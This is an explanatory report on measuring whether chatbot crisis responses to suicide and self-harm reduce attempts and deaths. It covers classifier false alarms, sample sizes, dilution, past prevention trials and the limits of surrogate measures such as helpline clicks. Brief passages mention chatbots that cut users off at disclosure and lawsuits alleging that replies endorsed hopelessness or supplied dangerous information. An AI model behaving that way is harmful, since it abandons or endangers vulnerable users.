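# Measuring whether chatbot crisis responses reduce suicide and self-harm

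## What a chatbot crisis response is and what reducing harm would mean

A chatbot crisis response is whatever a chatbot product does when a user signals a risk of suicide or self-harm. It includes the words of the reply, any banner or helpline number on the screen, any switch to a different model, and any alert to another person. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Meta AI all have some form of crisis response. Their makers mostly judge these responses by whether clinicians consider a reply appropriate or another language model scores it well. These judgments don't measure whether the responses lower the number of people who attempt suicide or die by it, which is much harder to determine.

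OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best-known estimate of how often users show signs of suicide risk. It estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but did not update the 0.15% estimate. If that share had stayed the same, it would represent about 1.35 million people a week. By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the same share, that would be about 1.5 million people.

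These figures estimate how many conversations appear to involve suicidal thoughts, and they can be higher or lower than the number of people at risk. They exclude people who never mention suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and may include people whose words a detection system misreads. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods matured.

### The responses in use

Nearly every large product offers a helpline referral. Search engines had done the same for more than a decade, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The number may appear in the reply itself or in a banner outside it. Claude's banner is triggered by a classifier, a separate small model that scans the conversation. Anthropic has said that this classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see the banner too. The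 banner offers helplines and a five-minute safety-planning tool from the nonprofit Koko, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The user can dismiss it, and it does not return for about two hours. Google's Gemini, by contrast, keeps its hotline option available for the rest of the conversation, through a one-touch panel for calling, texting or chatting that Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced in *An update on our mental health work*.

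A product may also refuse a request. ChatGPT is trained to decline requests for instructions and show local crisis resources instead. Saltz and Leibowicz compared published policies as of February 2026 and found that some products return only a hotline, while others continue the conversation. Whether a request counts as dangerous can depend on what the user wrote in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time so that the model can interpret an ordinary-looking request in light of a previous conversation.

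When the conversation continues, the model acknowledges the user's feelings, may suggest a grounding exercise (focusing attention on one's immediate surroundings), and points the user to a friend, a clinician or a helpline. Developers seem to be moving in this direction. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) reported that more than 75 clinicians had reviewed Meta AI's replies to teenagers, and that the company was using their comments to keep it from shutting down such conversations too abruptly.

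OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison that the switch is temporary and happens message by message. A single crisis conversation can therefore contain replies from two models, which makes it harder to attribute any benefit or harm to either one.

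The newest responses bring in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the procedure for adults:

- The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
- If automated monitoring picks up a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation directly.
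- A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, with a target of under an hour.
- If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and no transcript.

OpenAI can send similar notices to parents who link their account to their teenager's. Meta also uses human review before alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and it sends the alert when the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

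Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that, as of September 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that made such referrals as of February 2026. In July 2026, Meta announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services about Meta AI users, both adults and teenagers, who appear to be at imminent risk. Meta already contacts emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals the year before.

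A chatbot's crisis response can differ considerably from what the company announced. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised to notify parents in limited high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then had testers discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. The testers also judged that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. In *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, Chatterjee (2026) had trouble finding the setting for the adult version. Any study of a crisis response therefore has to record what appeared on the user's screen rather than rely on the company's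 description.

### From a message to a death

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. A suicide attempt is a potentially self-injurious act by someone with at least some wish to die. Self-harm is any intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, with or without that wish. Non-suicidal self-injury is self-injury with no intent to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. It raises the risk of later suicidal behaviour, and the two often occur in the same people, but it calls for different help. For example, dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the better-tested treatments, teaches people who injure themselves without suicidal intent other ways to cope, and may add intensive safety planning for people with suicidal thoughts.

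People do not move through these states in order. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that someone can approach a crisis and come back from it within one conversation. Most people at risk also never reach the last state. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred high-risk people die by suicide over a couple of years. Women attempt suicide more often than men, but men die by it more often. A response that mostly reached young women might therefore prevent many attempts but few deaths, so the choice of endpoint, the outcome that a study counts, matters a great deal.

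Several steps connect the chatbot to these endpoints. The user writes a message, the product detects risk in it, and the product replies. The user may then seek help, ideation may ease, and an attempt may or may not follow. Some attempts end in death. The effect can shrink at every step, so even under generous assumptions a response may prevent few attempts. To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose that 10,000 people at risk write to a chatbot, that it detects 80% of them and shows all 8,000 a helpline number, and that 5% of those make contact who would otherwise not have done so. Suppose too that contact lowers a person's risk of an attempt over the next three months from 2% to 1.5%. Then 400 more people contact a helpline, and the response prevents two attempts. Raising detection from 80% to 90% would prevent another quarter of an attempt.

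Some steps in the chain can be skipped. A good reply might ease ideation in someone who never contacts anybody, and an alert can bring help to someone who did not ask for it. Easing ideation directly matters because some users do not want a referral. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists what to do for people who would rather talk to the AI than to a human service among the open problems.

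### Harm reduction as a comparison

A response reduced harm if the people who received it came to less harm than they would have if the product had responded differently. Let Y(A) be 1 if a user attempts suicide within a fixed period after response A and 0 if not, and define Y(B) likewise for response B. The effect of A compared with B is the average of Y(A) − Y(B) over the users being studied, and a negative value means that A results in fewer attempts than B. Nobody can observe both Y(A) and Y(B) for the same person. A user who received a warm, careful reply and made no attempt in the next three months would probably have made none after receiving only a phone number, because most people who send crisis messages do not go on to attempt suicide.

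The effect of a crisis response is undefined until we specify what it is compared with. Suppose that, of 10,000 at-risk users, 60 would attempt suicide within three months if they received an ordinary answer with no crisis content, 57 if they received an older model's crisis reply, 54 if they received the new model's, and 52 if they received only a helpline number. The new model's reply would then prevent six attempts compared with the ordinary answer and three compared with the older model's reply, but lead to two more than the helpline number alone.

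Each comparison suits a different decision. Comparing a crisis response with no crisis response helps decide whether chatbots should have one, but the alternative needs to be specified, because the user might get an ordinary answer, or might have no chatbot and ring a friend instead. Comparing it with a bare helpline number tests whether the conversation adds anything to the simplest response available. Developers releasing a new model care about how it compares with the older one. OpenAI made this comparison in October 2025, when it estimated a 65% fall in replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet its own guidelines. That figure also covers only the replies, three steps into the chain.

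### How a response could do harm

The difference between A and B could plausibly be positive, for example if the chatbot ends the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts users off at the moment of disclosure in effect abandons them, and that this may itself be harmful. They add that clinicians would not regard a hotline number as a safety plan. But they base their argument on clinical practice between humans, which doesn't establish how often users experience a chatbot's short refusal as abandonment.

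A response can also discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Fear of "active rescue" (emergency intervention that can end in involuntary hospitalisation) already leads some people to avoid helplines or hide their thoughts from professionals. A teenager who learns that certain words trigger a notice to a parent may stop using those words or move to another chatbot. This harm would look like a success because the company's logs would show fewer conversations about suicide.

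Police involvement carries more direct dangers. People with lived experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency interventions are often fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of violence from law enforcement. This evidence comes from consultation and doesn't include a rate of harm per visit, and Meta's count of 19,000 referrals doesn't include outcomes. A chatbot's reply can also do harm by agreeing with a user's hopelessness or supplying dangerous information, and families have alleged in lawsuits that chatbots contributed to deaths. The Youth AI Safety Institute also worries about false reassurance, with parents trusting alerts that do not arrive.

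### Rare events and false alarms

Banners, routing and alerts all depend on a crisis classifier, a model that labels messages or conversations as showing possible risk. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. This can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common true cases are among everyone the classifier scans.

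The table shows how a classifier would sort one million weekly users. It uses OpenAI's 0.15% as the assumed base rate of conversations that really show suicidal planning or intent, and assumes 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Planning or intent present | Not present | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

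The positive predictive value is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. Roughly seven of every eight flagged users are not at risk, even though the classifier correctly classifies 99% of the people who are not at risk. OpenAI makes the same point using a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase the positive predictive value to about 57%.

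How serious a false alarm is depends on what the flag triggers. The user can dismiss an unneeded banner with a click, and Anthropic says it would rather show the banner too often than miss someone. An unneeded police visit is more serious. Human review before an alert removes some false alarms, but it delays the alert and means a stranger reads the conversation.

The figure also depends on what counts as a case. If 2% of the 1,500 users with planning or intent attempt suicide within a month, and nobody else does, 30 people make an attempt. If the classifier also catches 90% of them, 27 of the 11,335 flagged users go on to an attempt, or about one in 420. The stricter classifier would flag the same 27 people in a group of about 2,350, for an attempt rate of just over 1%. A company that moved from the stricter setting to the looser one would see the attempt rate among its flagged users fall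 to about a quarter of 1% without having helped anyone.

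## How many people a study needs when the outcome is rare

Because the attempt rate among flagged users changes with the classifier's settings, a company can't judge its crisis response by watching that rate over time. It would need to give different responses to two similar groups of users and count the suicide attempts or deaths in each. The comparison gives a clear answer only if enough of these events happen, so adding users helps only because it adds events.

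Suppose a company gives a new response to one million users, keeps the old response for another million, and follows everyone for a year. In the group with the old response, 140 people die by suicide. The new response prevents a fifth of suicides, so 112 people die by suicide in the other group. The difference is 28 deaths, but chance typically moves the difference between two counts of this size by about 16. Even with two million users, a study like this would detect the effect only about 43% of the time.

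### The number of events

Researchers usually express an effect on events over time as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means a 20% lower rate. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of equal size, the total number of events needed, D, is approximately:

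D = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

Here HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The first z is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power. If the events divide about equally between the groups, the standard error of the estimated ln HR is about 2/√D. For the test to detect an effect 80% of the time, the true ln HR has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting |ln HR| equal to 2.8 × 2/√D and solving for D gives the formula.

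For a hazard ratio of 0.8, ln HR is −0.223, and D is 4 × 7.85 / 0.0498, or about 630 events. A study with that many events has a one-in-five chance of missing the effect, and cutting that chance to one in ten takes about 840 events. Detecting harm from a response that raised the rate by 25% would also take about 630 events.

The 4 in the formula applies only to groups of equal size. A company might prefer to withhold a promising response from as few people as possible. If it kept only 5% of users on the old response, it would need about 3,300 events to detect the same effect.

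The required follow-up in person-years is the number of events divided by the event rate. One person-year is one person followed for a year, or four people followed for three months. The three rates in this table are assumed averages across the two groups, and the power is 80%.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Person-years at 14 deaths per 100,000 a year | Person-years at 0.3% a year | Person-years at 3% a year |
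| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 65 | 470,000 | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 1.8 million | 82,000 | 8,200 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 4.5 million | 210,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,800 | 20 million | 940,000 | 94,000 |
| 0.98 | 77,000 | 550 million | 26 million | 2.6 million |

The rate of 14 per 100,000 is close to national suicide rates. *Telehealth Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicide Prevention* (Baker, Starkey and colleagues, 2024) reports 49,449 suicides in the United States in 2022, which is roughly 15 per 100,000 people. *Implementation of an integrated community-based suicide prevention programme, Gujarat, India* (Vijayakumar, Pathare and colleagues, 2025) gives India's rate for the same year as 12.4 per 100,000, the country's highest on record.

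The other two rates, 0.3% a year for deaths and 3% a year for attempts, are guesses about flagged users. Developers do not appear to have published how many flagged users later attempt suicide or die by it, but research on patients offers some guidance. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the protocol for a large American trial, put the risk of an attempt at about 4% over 18 months among outpatients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts, or about 2.7% a year. Gunnell and Frankel (1994), in *Prevention of suicide*, reported that about 1% of people die by suicide in the year after they harm themselves. The rates among flagged users could be well below both figures, since many users are flagged by mistake.

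If 3% is about right, the largest chatbots have enough users for a study of attempts. Following 84,000 flagged users for three months would provide the 21,000 person-years, and ChatGPT may have more than a million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Learning which of them attempted suicide would be harder, because a company's own logs would miss most attempts.

A stricter classifier setting would leave researchers with fewer people to follow, but it would not increase the number of suicide attempts they observe. In the earlier example of one million weekly users, both settings flagged the same 27 people who attempted suicide within a month, so a one-month study would need about 23 million weekly users to reach 630 attempts with either setting. The stricter setting would save money if researchers had to interview everyone they followed.

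### Dilution

Planning for a hazard ratio of 0.8 means assuming that the response prevents a fifth of all the events the study counts, but many of those events may happen to people it never reached. Suppose a study counts every death by suicide in a population, the response reaches only people who account for 10% of those deaths, and it prevents 20% of the deaths among them. Of every 100 deaths, 90 happen anyway and the other 10 fall to 8. The overall hazard ratio is 0.98, and the study needs about 77,000 deaths, which is more than all the suicides in the United States in a year and a half.

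The number rises so steeply because the formula divides by the square of ln HR. Detecting an effect a tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as many events. Here the factor is about 122, because ln HR shrinks by a factor of about 11 rather than exactly 10.

A reach of 10% may be optimistic. Gunnell and Frankel found that only 4 to 7% of people who died by suicide had ever been in contact with the Samaritans, the British helpline. If the Samaritans had prevented a fifth of the suicides among people who had been in contact with them, the national total would have fallen by only about 1%. Gunnell and Frankel also concluded that no group was small enough to target easily and still accounted for a sizeable share of suicides. People who had recently left psychiatric hospitals and people with a history of self-harm came closest.

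False alarms hardly change the hazard ratio, because a flagged user who was never at risk adds to the number of people followed but almost nothing to the number of events. Dilution comes from people who attempt suicide or die after the product failed to detect their risk or after they ignored what it showed them. Researchers can remove the dilution from missed detection by analysing only flagged users, provided both groups are flagged in the same way.

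The measured effect is still diluted because many people ignore the advice. In the first section's example, a chatbot showed a helpline number to 8,000 people at risk, but only 5% of them made contact because of it. Within three months, 158 of them attempted suicide, compared with the 160 who would have done so without the number. That is a hazard ratio of about 0.99. To detect an effect that small, a trial would need to record nearly 200,000 attempts, which means following about ten million flagged users for three months.

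Among the 400 people who made contact because of the number, the risk of an attempt fell by a quarter. Detecting that hazard ratio of 0.75 takes only about 380 events. But researchers cannot identify who in the comparison group would have made contact if they had seen the number. Comparing people who called with people who did not would mix the effect of the helpline with whatever led some people to call. A fair comparison therefore has to include everyone who was meant to see the number, and the average effect across that group is correspondingly small.

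Some researchers have nonetheless used deaths in a whole region as their endpoint. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* is the protocol for a trial in the province of Noord-Brabant, where 365 people died by suicide in 2017. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 184 deaths in each year of the study to detect a 20% reduction. Noord-Brabant had more than that, but the programme would have to prevent a fifth of all suicides in the province, a total that includes people who never came into contact with it.

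### What trial planners have assumed

Planners have to guess how common the outcome will be in the comparison group and how much the treatment will reduce it. Their guesses vary widely, and so do the sizes of their trials. The trials range from one of a brief therapy after a suicide attempt, whose protocol is *Attempted suicide short intervention program for older adults 65+ (ASSIP-OA)*, to one of a prevention programme for whole villages in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Pathare, Shields-Zeeman and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme*. Three others fall between them: Baker and colleagues' trial of therapy by video, the American outreach trial, and a Japanese trial of support from case managers, described in the protocol *A randomized controlled multicenter trial of post-suicide attempt case management*.

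| Trial | Outcome | Assumed risk in the comparison group | Assumed reduction | Planned participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief therapy for people over 65 | Repeat attempts | 30% during follow-up | Two-thirds | 132 |
| Therapy by video, United States | Attempts | 40% | Half | 82 |
| Case management, Japan | Repeat suicidal behaviour, including deaths | 15% a year | 30% | 842 |
| Outreach, United States | Attempts | 3.8% over 18 months | 25% | 19,500 |
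| Village programme, Gujarat | Attempts and deaths | 1% a year | 20% | 146,184 |

We can check the formula against the Japanese plan because its planners worked from the number of events. They wanted 90% power to detect a fall in the annual rate from 15% to 10.5%, and expected 296 events, close to the formula's result of about 290.

Baker and colleagues' plan looks optimistic even under its own assumptions. They aimed for 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.5 and used a one-sided test, which tests for an effect in only one direction and so needs fewer events. By the formula, the study would still need to record attempts by about 51 people. At the assumed attempt rates of 20% and 40%, about 25 of the 82 participants would make one.

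The trial eventually compared 51 people who had brief cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches skills for managing suicidal crises, with 45 who had a more general supportive therapy. Over a year, 11 people in the first group and 12 in the second attempted suicide. The hazard ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 2.27, so the therapy could have cut the rate of attempts by more than half or more than doubled it.

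Baker and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the therapy reduced attempts by about 41%, because they also counted repeat attempts by the same person. That gave 36 attempts in the therapy group and 56 in the comparison group. Repeat attempts provide less information than the same number of attempts by different people, since a few people can account for much of the total. One participant in the comparison group made ten attempts. Baker and colleagues also counted attempts that the person began and then abandoned, and attempts that someone or something else interrupted. Only 12 of the 92 were actual attempts, five in one group and seven in the other.

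The 41% reduction may be right, but it is much less certain than readers might assume from its size. The comparison group also had a higher median number of past attempts at the start (six versus three). Baker and colleagues adjusted for this, but adjustment is less reliable when so few people have the outcome.

Small trials also exaggerate a treatment's effect when only the successful ones attract attention. With 50 events, an estimated reduction must be at least 43% to be statistically significant. If the true reduction is 20%, every trial of that size that finds a significant reduction will report more than twice the true effect. A later trial planned around such a result will also be too small. The assumptions for the trial of people over 65 came partly from an earlier study in which 26.7% of the comparison group and 8.3% of the treated group made another attempt. A chatbot's reply is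 a much weaker intervention than a course of therapy, so these reductions are a poor guide to what it might achieve.

Larger trials are hard to fill. Baker and colleagues invited 768 people and randomised 98. In a review of 1,205 suicide prevention studies, trouble recruiting accounted for about 29% of early stops, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. The American outreach team avoided much of this difficulty by finding people through depression questionnaires that health systems already used. Physician's Weekly reported that the team randomised 18,882 people in four systems, close to its target. Chatbot companies could find participants in a similar way.

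### The Gujarat trial

Even a large trial can have too few events to detect an effect. Pathare and colleagues wanted to detect a 20% reduction in suicides and attempts combined, and assumed 10 such events per 1,000 people a year. They calculated that they needed 60,901 people. They doubled this to about 122,000 because they were assigning whole villages to the programme, and people in the same village tend to resemble one another. They then raised the total to 146,184 to allow for people leaving the study.

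The programme combined lessons in schools, measures to reduce access to means of suicide, and training for community health workers. Vijayakumar and colleagues reported results from 116 villages with roughly 294,000 person-years of follow-up, about twice as much as planned. But there were only 136 suicides and attempts in the programme villages and 147 in the comparison villages, or about 95 and 97 per 100,000 person-years, a tenth of the assumed rate. The trial had 283 events in total, while the formula requires about 630, or about 1,260 after doubling to account for people being grouped in villages.

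Much of the shortfall was in recorded attempts. Pathare and colleagues had little local data on attempts and used estimates from studies of 10 to 40 attempts per suicide. The surveillance system recorded 173 attempts and 110 deaths, fewer than two attempts per death. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have missed some cases. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it planned a study around an assumed attempt rate of 3% and then found only a fraction of the attempts. One safeguard is to run the study until it records the required number of events instead of stopping on a fixed date.

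The combined rate ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.27). For deaths alone it was 0.57 (0.32 to 1.02). The researchers concluded in the abstract that the programme reduced suicide deaths, although the interval for deaths includes 1 and they had not designed the trial to detect a difference in deaths. The programme villages had 44 suicides in both the year before the programme and the year after it, while suicides in the comparison villages rose from 38 to 66. The estimated benefit therefore depends entirely on the rise in the comparison villages. The programme may have prevented a similar rise in its own villages, or the rise may have been chance.

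Combining deaths and attempts raised the number of events but made the result harder to interpret. Attempts were slightly more common in the programme villages. As one possible explanation, Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest that the programme made attempts less likely to be fatal. If so, someone who would otherwise have died would survive and be counted as an attempt, leaving the combined total unchanged. The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Suicide* (2002) points out that the two counts also overlap, because some people who attempt suicide during a study may die by suicide before it ends.

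Using deaths alone avoids this problem but requires many more people. Gunnell and Frankel, assessing a British government target of a 15% reduction in suicide, warned that trials of population-wide measures would have to be very large. According to the formula, detecting a 15% reduction takes about 1,190 deaths. Even among people who have recently harmed themselves, 1% of whom die by suicide within a year, that means following about 119,000 people for a year.

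### When nobody dies

A small study will often record no suicides. Suppose each person has a probability p of dying by suicide during the study. The chance that none of n people dies by suicide is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a study of n people records no suicides, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

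*Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* (Shi, Sutori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 articles on programmes for men, who die by suicide two to four times as often as women. Only one study counted suicide deaths, and it recorded none. The largest randomised trial had 478 men. Even in a trial of that size, zero deaths would still be consistent with a risk of up to 0.63%, about 45 times an annual rate of 14 per 100,000.

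A company might likewise follow the first 1,000 flagged users who received a new crisis response and report that none died within three months. By the rule of three, their risk could still be as high as 0.3% over those months, or about 1.2% a year. If the true rate were 0.3% a year, the company would expect 0.75 deaths and would see none about 47% of the time, even if the response had no effect. The company would also need to be sure it knew about every death.

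A trial with only a handful of deaths also gives little evidence about whether a treatment prevents suicide. *A brief psychological intervention to reduce repetition of self-harm* reports a trial of 518 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. Within six months, one person in the treated group and two in the comparison group had died by suicide. Taken literally, the treatment halved the risk, but the approximate confidence interval runs from a 95% reduction to more than a fivefold increase. If a treatment has no effect and three people die, all three deaths will fall in the same group one time in four. At least six deaths, all in one group, are needed for the difference to reach the conventional 5% significance level.

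### Combining trials with no events

Standard methods for pooling many small trials in a meta-analysis fail when events are this rare. They usually calculate an odds ratio for each trial (the odds of the event in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group) and then average the logarithms of these ratios. If one group has no deaths, the ratio is zero or infinite and has no usable logarithm. If neither group has any, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

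A common fix for zero counts is to add half an event to every count, but this can create an apparent effect when the groups differ in size. Suppose that nobody dies among 100 treated people or among 300 people in the comparison group. After the correction, the odds of death appear about three times as high in the treated group.

Riblet, Shiner and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies to prevent death by suicide*, used the Peto method instead. For each trial, this method calculates how many of the deaths would be expected in the treated group if the treatment had no effect, subtracts that from the actual number in that group, and pools the differences across trials. It doesn't require adding half-events. They also included trials in which nobody died, which they considered more conservative. But in the Peto method, both the difference and the weight are zero for such a trial, so including it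 doesn't change the estimate.

Their clearest positive result came from three trials of the World Health Organization's brief intervention and contact programme, an information session followed by regular calls or visits for up to 18 months. Three of 1,041 people in the programme died by suicide, compared with 24 of 987 in the comparison groups, an odds ratio of 0.20. Detecting an effect this large takes few events, but 27 deaths are still few for estimating its size. The Peto method can also be inaccurate when effects are very large.

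The choice of statistical method can determine whether a study finds an effect. Riblet and colleagues analysed 14 drug trials, with 2,443 participants, in two ways. The Peto method gave an odds ratio of 0.21 with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.86, which would count as a significant reduction in suicide. A Poisson regression, which accounts for how long each trial followed people and allows the effect to vary between trials, gave a rate ratio of 0.10 with an interval from 0.00 to 32.27. They concluded that there was no evidence of a benefit. That seems right, because a finding is unreliable if another reasonable method doesn't reproduce it.

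Another way to get enough events is to combine several outcomes. Zainal (2023), in *Is combined antidepressant medication (ADM) and psychotherapy better than either monotherapy*, had too few trials with suicide deaths to analyse them separately, so the main analysis combined deaths with attempts, psychiatric emergency visits and hospital admissions. This produced enough events to compare treatments for depression. Combining outcomes this way would suit a study of chatbot crisis responses less well, because an emergency visit may mean that a user in danger followed the chatbot's advice.

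## When a substitute measure can stand in for suicide or attempts

Researchers can measure something quicker or more common, such as suicidal ideation or clicks on a helpline link, instead of counting deaths and attempts. A measure used as a substitute in this way is called a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trials of this kind, says that surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, and can avoid ethical or practical obstacles. It also warns that they leave more doubt about a treatment's effect and may provide too little information about its harms.

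### Why prediction is not enough

Researchers usually propose a surrogate because it predicts the outcome. They show this by comparing different people, such as those with severe suicidal ideation and those with none. That comparison doesn't show what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the surrogate, which a trial needs to establish.

The best-known failure of a substitute measure comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), or CAST, compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebos. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) noted that nobody had known whether suppressing the extra beats lowered the risk. CAST enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment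 was bound to look good by the substitute measure.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo.

If people who click on a helpline link attempt suicide less often only because they were already more willing to accept help, persuading more people to click would not prevent attempts.

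### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He turned this into two main conditions. Here S is a person's history on the surrogate up to time t, Z is the treatment they received, and λ is the rate of the true outcome:

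- λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). Among people with the same surrogate history, the outcome is equally common whichever treatment they received.
- λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). The surrogate carries some information about the outcome.

Prentice's second condition, that the surrogate predicts the outcome, is fairly easy to show. The first is much harder to meet because it requires the treatment's entire effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. Prentice also had to exclude cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate but the resulting effects on the outcome exactly cancel out.

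The reasoning is easiest to follow with a yes-or-no surrogate. Let p be the share of users who click on a helpline link, r₁ the risk of an attempt among those who click, and r₀ the risk among those who don't. The overall risk is:

R = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀

If the risk of an attempt among people who click (r₁) and among people who don't (r₀) are each the same under two replies, the overall risk can differ only if the share of people who click (p) differs. If r₁ is also lower than r₀, the reply that a larger share of people click on must have the lower overall risk.

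Whether a measure can serve as a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared, so Prentice thought it impractical to look for a universal one. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, clicks might be a reasonable surrogate for comparing two positions of the same helpline banner, but they are a poor one for comparing replies that differ in warmth, because warmth could affect people who never click.

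Changing the definition of the surrogate may not help. Prentice considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for breast cancer death in screening trials. The definition has to be broad enough to leave out only cancers that carry minimal risk, yet narrow enough that women who meet it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening it to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. A company that counted any contact with a helpline, friend or doctor would have the same problem. It would capture more of the ways a reply can help, but it would count a text to a friend the same as a long call with a counsellor.

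### More clicks and more attempts

Suppose a company compares two crisis responses, showing each to 10,000 flagged users. The new response promotes the helpline more strongly, and more people click. But those who don't click feel dismissed, and their risk rises. The numbers in this table are assumed.

| | Old reply | New reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who click | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempt risk among them | 2% | 2% |
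| Users who don't click | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Attempt risk among them | 3% | 3.5% |
| Total attempts | 20 + 270 = 290 | 40 + 280 = 320 |

Clicks double, and attempts rise by about 10%. If the risk among non-clickers had stayed at 3%, there would have been 280 attempts with the new reply, ten fewer than with the old one. That benefit is so small that an increase in risk from 3% to 3.125% among non-clickers would cancel it.

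The company would also detect the improvement in clicks long before the harm from more attempts. A trial with about 200 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in clicks. Detecting the rise in attempts would take about 3,200 attempts, or roughly 106,000 users, by the formula in the previous section.

This is what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. In the example, people who click must be at lower risk, the new reply must not reduce clicks, and the new reply must not raise the risk either among people who click or among people who don't. The example meets only the first two. Checking the third requires data on attempts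 under both replies, which the company hoped to avoid collecting.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate has a beneficial effect on the outcome, so knowing that clicking lowers risk doesn't rule it out. In the example, the new reply would still do harm even if the helpline were the entire reason that clickers have a lower risk.

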